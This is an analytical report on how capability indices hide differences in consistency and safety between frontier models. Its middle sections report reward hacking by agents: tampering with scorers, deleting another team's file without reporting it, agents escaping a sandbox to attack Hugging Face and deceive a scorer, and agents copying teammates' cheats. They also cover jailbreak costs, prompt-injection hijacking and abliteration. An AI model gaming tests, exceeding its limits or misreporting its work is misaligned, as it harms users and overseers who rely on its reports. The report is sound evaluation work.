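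If every try had the same independent chance of success, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 tries right about 70% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 34%. Their actual scores are much higher because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models in the main comparison, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. These consistent failures are easier to manage because a company can find them in testing and avoid using the model for such tasks.

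In all three pairs, the less consistent model is a Claude model, and the difference is especially large on vision questions. This fits Epoch AI's earlier finding that Claude models tend to be worse at vision than their general ability would suggest. Refusals explain a small part of the difference, since only Anthropic's models refused any of these harmless questions. Counting every failure to answer as correct would raise Fable 5.2's score from 73.7% to 76.9%, still about 15 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

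The exam makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. People got 90.8% of their answers right on the original question in each family. The exam doesn't let models use tools, so it can't measure how often an agent would notice and correct its own mistake.

Unreliability is a much bigger problem for a customer than for an attacker. A company that automates its invoices needs the model to be right nearly every time, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each of Kimi K3's attempts at the simulated network attack has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Attempts can also be cheap: AISI estimated that a full-length one with GLM-5.2 costs $46. Against a real company, failed attempts might alert the defenders,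 which would make repetition less effective.

### How often equal scores hid a large gap

The table covers eight pairs of models that were within two points of each other on the Artificial Analysis index, or roughly tied on the ECI. A gap counts as large if it is at least 10 percentage points or 100 Elo points and is unlikely to be due to chance. A 100-point Elo lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

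| Pair and index scores | Large gap | No large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (57), Opus 4.8 (56) | AA-Briefcase, 1543 and 1347 | GDPval-AA, 1668 and 1600; ExploitBench, 32% and 38% |
| Kimi K3 (57), GPT-5.5 (55) | GDPval-AA, 1668 and 1494 | ExploitBench, 32% and 41%; network attack, 1 and 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (57), GPT-5.6 Sol (59) | | AA-Briefcase, 1543 and 1501; GDPval-AA, 1668 and 1748 |
| Fable 5 (60), GPT-5.6 Sol (59) | | AA-Briefcase, 1574 and 1501; GDPval-AA, 1760 and 1748 |
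| Opus 4.8 (56), GPT-5.5 (55) | CTF-Archive-Diamond, 48% and 71%; PortBench, 61% and 78%; GDPval-AA, 1600 and 1494 | ExploitBench, 38% and 41%; SWE-Bench Verified, 87% and 81% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (both 169) | Consistency, 63% and 83% | Cyber ECI, both 171 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 (both 166) | Consistency, 77% and 50% | |
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (roughly tied) | Consistency, 74% and 92% | GDPx, 16% and 19% |

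Eight of the 20 comparisons show a large gap, and the share varies widely by skill. The gap is large in only one of the six hacking comparisons, four of the 11 on office, software and other professional work, and all three on consistency. If Kimi K3's ExploitBench score was three points too high, its gap with GPT-5.5 would also count as large, raising the hacking count to two of six.

These figures are a rough guide. The pairs are those that happen to have published results, several models appear more than once, and all three consistency results come from a single exam whose makers chose questions that trip models up. A stricter definition of "large" would lower the count. But if the comparisons are at all typical, someone who assumes that two tied models are about equally good at a particular kind of task will be badly wrong roughly two times in five.

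## Models with similar capability scores and different safety behaviour

If safety improved along with general capability, a capability index would also be a rough safety index, and two models with the same score would probably be about equally safe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for this view, finding that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined track general capability closely. The title refers to the danger that a developer could train a bigger model, see its safety scores rise, and present a gain in general capability as progress on safety.

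### Which safety tests rise with ability

Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis to give each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on 12 ability tests. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then rescored the safety benchmarks so that a higher result always meant a safer model, and calculated each benchmark's rank correlation with the capability score. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to do better on the safety test.

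| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79 and 0.62 |
| Answering hard questions used in research on supervising AI (GPQA, QuALITY) | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Coping with tricky or altered text (three tests) | 0.46 to 0.82 |
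| Accurate confidence, by Brier score (correlation with accuracy) | 0.96 |
| Accurate confidence, by calibration error alone (correlation with accuracy) | 0.20 |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
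| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Two of the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so by this measure ETHICS and TruthfulQA are hard to tell apart from ability tests.

The safety tests that correlate highly with capability mostly reward knowledge or skill. A model that knows more about the world is better at recognising that an act is wrong, but may still commit the act. On MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy, the two tests of what models tend to do, the more capable models behaved worse. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between ability and behaviour, but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlations, because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability.

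In half of the bias test BBQ, the context supplies the answer, and results correlated with capability at 0.77. In the other half, the context is ambiguous, and the correlation was −0.37. Google DeepMind has reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety measure, even though BBQ's makers present those questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones.

The two calibration results in the table show how a scoring formula can do the same thing. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose model A gets 90% of questions right but always states 80% confidence, while model B gets 60% right and always states 60% confidence. A's Brier score is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.10. B's is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Lower is better, so A gets the better score, although only B's confidence matches its accuracy.

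A capability index is informative about a safety property when the two are strongly correlated, whether positively or negatively. The clearest example is hazardous knowledge, where the correlation is at least 0.81 in absolute value. Two models with the same index score probably have about the same amount of knowledge that could help an attacker, and a model with a higher score probably has more. The index is almost useless for predicting resistance to jailbreaks. By the approximation in the section on inferred indices, the spread in resistance to human-written jailbreaks among models with the same capability score is about 95% of the spread among all models, compared with 57% for ETHICS scores.

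These figures are dated. The strongest models in the study included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and developers have since put much more work into safeguards. The study also covered models as small as Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Correlations across such a wide range of capability overstate how similarly models of near-equal capability perform, on both safety and capability tests.

Newer evidence on single behaviours also shows safety differences that capability doesn't fully explain. Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 frontier models working as agents. They made over 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against the most robust model to 8.5% against the least robust. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) concludes that a model's family and training mattered more than its raw capability. CAISI's *Insights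 into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports a little more cautiously that robustness did not correlate "uniformly" with capability. The two may still be related, but not closely enough for a buyer to rely on capability scores instead of testing for hijacking.

### How often agents cheat

The most direct evidence on models with similar capability scores concerns cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan has tested 20 models for it and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. The 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100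 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on ECI, but Astra's cheating rate was 0.8% and Fable 5.2's was 4.1%. The evidence for a difference is only moderate. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If Fable 5.2's interval is similar, Astra's rate is just below the bottom of it. Astra probably cheats less in these scenarios, but Fable 5.2's true rate could be less than twice Astra's or as much as ten times as high.

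Some other models cheated far more often. The rate was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance, but they are evidence that an index hides a safety difference only if another model with a similar index score cheats much less.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60 and 59 on the Artificial Analysis index. Faisal reports that the Gemini 4 models cheated at rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, so Carbon cheated at least about twice as often as Opus 5.5.

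Across all 20 models, more capable models may well cheat less. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models lead the capability indices. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for its less capable predecessor, Claude Opus 5. So a reader who knew only the index scores could probably guess that Fable 5.2 cheats less than a weak model, but not whether it cheats more or less than GPT-6.2 Astra.

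Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the results because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Developers also fund some of its contests. Reflection, an AI company, says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it is co-sponsoring a Gray Swan hijacking challenge with other frontier labs. Gray Swan might hesitate to embarrass its customers, and it also gains when people worry about unsafe models. The results don't appear to favour its partners. A Google model has the worst cheating rate and an Nvidia model did worst on hijacking, although Google DeepMind helped build one of Gray Swan's hijacking contests and Nvidia is working with it on 12 new tests.

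### How the cheating rate depends on the test

An earlier set of results from the UK's AI Security Institute puts the two leading developers in a different order. In the institute's cyber tests, a model must find a hidden piece of text within set limits, and any banned shortcut counts as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs per model. The five-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is probably not due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 may be.

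OpenAI's models cheated somewhat more than an Anthropic model in July, but OpenAI's newest model cheated less than Anthropic's in December. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between, or its models may cheat more on hacking challenges than on ordinary tasks. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the two evaluators tested different generations of models.

Models also cheat in different ways. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment. A test that covered only one of these kinds of cheating would undercount cheating by the other developer's models. The institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, "and not just raw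 capability".

The details of the setting can matter just as much. Forkast reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. But in the institute's tests, Sol cheated slightly less than GPT-5.4, though that difference could be due to chance.

Evaluations also disagree because they detect cheating in different ways. Evaluators usually rely on people or other AI models to review what an agent did, but Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but it covers only the planted loopholes. Asking the model doesn't help much either, since UK AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

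A larger problem is that an agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat more often in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

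The difference between 0.8% and 4.1% looks small compared with swings of that size. Someone who plans to run hundreds of agents together should want the rates for teams, and either GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 might have the lower one. As a practical example of the danger, Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the scorer.

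### What it costs to defeat the safeguards

Misuse safeguards differ between developers much more than most capability scores do. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

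*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for either at more than $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were each jailbroken for under $300. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every domain and $24 for cyber alone.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60 and 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, so in this case similar capability went with similar safeguards. But FAR.AI found only a lower limit on each model's jailbreak cost, so the true costs could be far apart. The dollar figures also depend on FAR.AI's own tools, and it held some attacks back. FAR.AI says a skilled attacker could probably find many more jailbreaks, which would make all the figures too optimistic. Comparing the two pairs is still informative because all four models faced the same attacks.

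Gray Swan found in its own tests that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to InternetUA. The company's headline figures for these tests give the chance that a model's safeguards fail in a single attempt, so they understate the risk from someone who keeps trying.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and their nearest rivals

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The models also differed in capability, as the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

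A buyer who applied those figures to every Chinese model would have been wrong about GLM-5.2 nine months later. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks and chose the best one for each model, malicious task and hiding place. None of them ever hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones. The result from the public attacks alone would have suggested that GLM-5.2 was secure. (The tailored test used only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is weaker evidence about the exact order.)

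GLM-5.2's refusals depended just as much on the test. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build exploits. Public jailbreaks didn't overcome most of these refusals, and often made its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones.

The comparison with the American models doesn't hold capability constant. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, but the American models in its safeguard tests were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a better match for capability. It trailed GLM-5.2 by seven points on the Artificial Analysis index but nearly matched it on CAISI's tests of software, science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 was still harder to hijack than DeepSeek V4 Pro and answered fewer of the biology questions.

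Kimi K3 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from building exploits or attacking a simulated network. The public version of Opus 4.8 has system-level safeguards that interfere with such work. A member of the public would therefore get more help with an attack from Kimi K3, even though Opus 4.8 is slightly better at building exploits.

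### The model and the system around it

Some of these differences come from the models themselves, and others from the filters and monitors that developers run around them. The table sorts six pairs of models by where their differences come from.

| Pair | Capability | Safety result | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Same underlying model | Only Fable has the strong cyber and biology safeguards | Surrounding system |
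| Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 and 56 on the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3's safeguards don't stop exploit development | Mostly surrounding system |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Within about two points on seven CAISI tests | GLM-5.2 is harder to hijack and answers fewer sensitive biology questions | Model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied on ECI | Cheating in 0.8% and 4.1% of runs | Mostly model |
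| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 and 60 on the Artificial Analysis index | Cheating in 4.1% of runs, and in at least 8.0% | Mostly model |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 and 59 on the Artificial Analysis index | No universal jailbreak found for either | No difference found |

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest evidence of a difference between the models themselves, because CAISI ran both on its own servers without added filters. The first pair most clearly shows a difference caused by safeguards, since the underlying model is identical. That difference would show up in a capability index only if the safeguards happened to block some of its test questions.

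Developers can quickly change the system around a model. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 before re-releasing it, so an old safety result no longer described the product people could buy. A model's tendency to cheat is harder to fix because it comes largely from training. Prompts and software can still reduce it, so an evaluator's result may not apply to a company with a different set-up.

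Safeguards outside the model also depend on the developer keeping control of it. When OpenAI or Anthropic runs a closed model, every request passes through the company's servers, where classifiers can block it and staff can ban the account. People who use an open-weight model can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it on their own computers. The developer's filters don't apply there unless the user installs them.

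A copy of an open-weight model includes its trained refusals, but whoever holds the copy can change them through further training or through abliteration, which alters the weights to remove refusals. The developer can't undo the change or recall the copy. So even a perfect refusal score would be less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

Mistral told Axios that customers can add their own safety controls. That is a good answer for hijacking and cheating, because the company running an agent wants to prevent both and has no reason to remove the protections. It doesn't address misuse, where the person running the model is the attacker. Even well-meaning companies may not get round to adding controls. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that anyone hosting an open-weight model for their staff would want to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

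### First on capability and ninth on risk

The Center for AI Safety ranks models on both capability and risk. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on the center's text and vision capability boards, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second. On the Risk Index, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest and Gemini 3 Pro came ninth.

Ranking first and second doesn't mean two models are equally capable. The Center for AI Safety reported that Gemini 3 Pro beat slightly older models by double digits on some tests, though Opus 4.5 scored 0.2 points higher on SWE-Bench, a coding test. Gemini 3 Pro's ninth place also doesn't show how much riskier it was, because the eight models ranked above it could have had nearly equal scores.

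The choice of tests also made a contrast like this more likely. *Safetywashing*, written mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, recommends building safety benchmarks that don't correlate with capability. The Risk Index includes MACHIAVELLI, along with tests of jailbreak resistance and overconfidence. In the 2024 results, more capable models had little or no advantage on tests of these kinds. An index based on TruthfulQA and ETHICS would probably have put Gemini 3 Pro much nearer the top. The Risk Index is still the better choice for anyone who wants information that isn't already available from the capability boards.

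Opus 4.5 ranked best on the Risk Index, but Anthropic's own audit found that it was somewhat vulnerable to certain jailbreaks and had some tendency to be dishonest and to notice when it was being tested.

Developers' safety rankings also change quickly. By December 2026, two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, had the best hijacking results on Gray Swan's tracker. A buyer who had ruled out Google in 2025 as the less safe company would have missed this.

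### Whether safety tests rank models alike

Results on different safety tests agree to some extent. GPT-6.2 Astra, its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon come in the same order on three of Gray Swan's tests:

| Gray Swan test (lower is better) | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, share of runs | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| Chemical misuse, chance of a break in one attempt | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
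| Biological misuse, chance of a break in one attempt | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was both the most vulnerable model to hijacking and the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded. The success rate against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, was 0.3%.

The models rank differently on resistance to hijacking than on cheating. An attacker who tries 15 different hijacking attacks has a 2.3% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and the Claude models are slightly easier to hijack. On cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 do clearly better than the Gemini 4 models. Someone might therefore reasonably choose a Gemini model for an agent that reads untrusted email and a Claude model for one that works unsupervised on a shared system.

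Sorting models by whether their weights are open doesn't consistently separate safer models from less safe ones either. Open-weight models were much easier to hijack. The chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nemotron. But in the cheating test, two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more often than all four open-weight models, whose rates ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%.

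The size of the gap between two models depends on whether vulnerability is measured per attack or over a series of attacks. Over 15 attacks, Nemotron looks about 1.5 times as vulnerable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, the 15-attack results would correspond to success rates of about 17% and 7% per attack, making Nemotron about 2.6 times as vulnerable. Both ratios are correct, so a developer could report whichever made its model look better.

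Safety tests may disagree partly because improving one kind of behaviour can make another worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent studies in which training models to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. It also reports that several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on the safety benchmark AILuminate under normal use, but every model's safety performance fell under jailbreak attempts. A developer that trained mainly for the normal-use rating could produce a model that behaves safely in normal use but not under attack.

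## Policy decisions that rest on a single number

Officials often have to act before evaluators have finished testing a model. Some decisions require only a rough idea of how capable models are, which a capability index can provide. Others depend on one ability or one kind of behaviour.

| Decision | What the answer depends on | What a capability index contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting AI progress | How fast the best models improve over several years | Much of the evidence |
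| Choosing which models to test first | A rough order of ability | A good first list |
| Approving a release | Whether the model could cause serious harm, and whether its safeguards hold | A reason to test |
| Controlling exports | What a rival could do with the chips or the model | Background |
| Buying a model for a public service | Results on that service's own tasks, cost, resistance to hijacking | A shortlist |
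| Requiring safeguards | One dangerous ability, and who controls the weights | A trigger for closer tests |

An agency that can examine only ten of a hundred models in depth could reasonably start with those that score highest on the index. Ren and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge closely tracks general capability, at least among the chat models of 2024. But this selection would miss a specialised model, such as one trained mainly on biology, and a popular, easily hijacked model with a middling score. The agency could keep two or three of its ten places for models like these.

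### Measuring the pace of progress

A good argument for a single number is that individual tests track progress badly. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Anyone who followed only MMLU would have thought progress had almost stopped.

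ECI supports the opposite conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI also found that growth in the time horizon measured by METR, the evaluation nonprofit, accelerated by 40% in October 2024. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% chance of success.

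*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum post, argues that a higher benchmark score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but may not show how much better. If so, nobody can use the scores to measure whether AI progress is accelerating, because that requires comparing the sizes of gains.

This objection is serious, and it partly applies to the time horizon too, even though hours have a plainer meaning than ECI points. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. On an ordinary scale, the same trend would look like constant acceleration. Still, growth in both measures sped up in 2024, and because they are built in different ways, the change is less likely to be an artefact of ECI's scale.

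When Epoch AI launched ECI in 2025, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a fixed conversion rate, and its own acceleration figures suggest that the rate changes over time. ECI growth rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate and time-horizon growth to 1.4 times, so each doubling came to correspond to about 36% more ECI points than before.

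The conversion rate matters when people extrapolate from index scores to time horizons. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 and GPT-5 scores 150. At 5 points per doubling, Fable 5.2 should handle tasks about 28 times as long. If the rate has drifted by another 36% since the launch, to 6.8 points, the estimate falls to about 12 times. A policymaker who needs to know how long a 2026 model can work alone should therefore use a directly measured time horizon.

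A single model's score can also look like a change in trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* used ECI scores to argue that Anthropic's progress had sped up sharply with Claude Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's own fit, that model was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. But Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards, was only about one point above the old trend. Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, so its score doesn't refute the acceleration, but forecasters should wait for several frontier models before they revise the trend.

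### How far behind is China?

The gap between American and Chinese models is probably the comparison that matters most for policy, and published estimates of it differ widely.

| Estimate by | Size or direction of the gap | What the estimate compares |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About two months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, on tests DeepSeek chose |
| CAISI | About eight months, and widening | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, on nine tests in five domains |
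| Artificial Analysis | Roughly constant | US and Chinese models, on a weighted average of tests |
| Stanford's AI Index | Nearly closed | The top US and Chinese models |
| Epoch AI | Four months in general, six to seven in hacking | The best open-weight and closed models |

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts the widening gap that CAISI reports with the constant one that Artificial Analysis reports, and suggests that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. That may be true, but the two organisations could also disagree because they use different scales.

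Suppose the best Chinese model solves 50% of tasks and the best American one 55%, and that a year later they solve 90% and 95%. An average of percentages correctly shows that the American model's lead in tasks solved is 5 points both times. CAISI's scale, which depends on the odds of success, also correctly shows the lead growing from about 37 points to about 136, because the American model now fails only half as often as the Chinese one.

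This can't be the whole explanation, because Artificial Analysis regularly replaces tests that have become too easy. The choice of tests matters too. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst on CAISI's hacking, non-public software and puzzle tests, so an index that gave those tests less weight would show a smaller gap.

Converting a gap from points into months can change the conclusion. If the frontier used to gain 7 ECI points a year and now gains 14, a steady lag of eight months grows from less than 5 points to more than 9. An analyst measuring in months could truthfully report that China is keeping pace, while one measuring in points could truthfully report that it is falling further behind.

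Stanford's 2025 AI Index compares the top American and Chinese models by their LMArena ratings, which are based on users' votes. It reports that the American model's lead fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero on an Elo-type scale is arbitrary. Ratings of 1,400 and 1,376 differ by about 1.7%, but subtracting 1,000 from both would make the difference about 6%, and the higher-rated model would still be expected to win about 53% of votes. Most users' questions also don't require a long project or a working exploit, so two models can be nearly tied on LMArena and still differ greatly in hacking ability.

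American developers have restricted access to some of their strongest models, so a comparison of publicly available models will understate what American companies have built. That comparison is right for forecasting what Chinese companies will sell next year, but not for judging national capabilities.

### What officials did with the gap

Officials have used a short gap between American and Chinese AI to support different policies. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was perhaps three to six months behind and warned that tight American regulation could hand the market to Chinese companies.

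In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited China's progress as a reason for tougher measures. Their recommendations include building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, tracking where companies use those models, and penalising developers that copy American models' abilities. In the foreword, the chairmen reject the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity.

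The chairmen were right to look at hacking separately, but the lag in their main example is only slightly shorter than six months. They cite an American developer's finding in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

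The example is worrying instead because, as the chairmen note, anyone can download the Zhipu model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A model that can do serious damage isn't safe just because it is five months behind the frontier. Even a two-year lag wouldn't make it safe if the model could still break into a bank.

The gap between American and Chinese models is also weak evidence about whether export controls work. A long gap might mean that a chip shortage is holding Chinese developers back, or that they are slower for some other reason. A short gap might mean that the controls have failed, or that Chinese developers are training on American models' outputs, as the committees believe. More chip controls would do little to stop this copying, which companies can fight by detecting fraudulent accounts. Officials choosing between these policies need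 evidence about how Chinese developers built their models, which capability scores don't provide.

### A proposed limit on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using one number to restrain AI development itself. The number is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. At each step the model assigns a probability p to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next:

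loss = average of −log(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that other methods mainly harness it. He published OpenAI's own figures and suggested that developers adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Perplexity has an advantage over benchmarks here because, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

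On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could relax the limits as safety methods improve, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

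Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied four days later. He welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of ECI:

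| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to about 19 months of progress at the recent pace. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one. A safety limit needs the upper bound to rule out models that are too capable.

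OpenAI's history supports the same point over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly everything else OpenAI released before 2026.

That comparison is uncertain because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If one system splits a word into two tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity per token is √8, or about 2.8. A system that treats the word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/8 predicts it equally well, but its perplexity is 8. Developers also use different test texts, so Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. A third party could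 remove much of this uncertainty by testing every model on the same texts and measuring loss per character.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily worsen a model's perplexity without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. More subtly, giving 1% of tokens a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 2 would raise a model's perplexity by about 9%. Auditors would need to inspect the training data and methods, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to see what it could really do.

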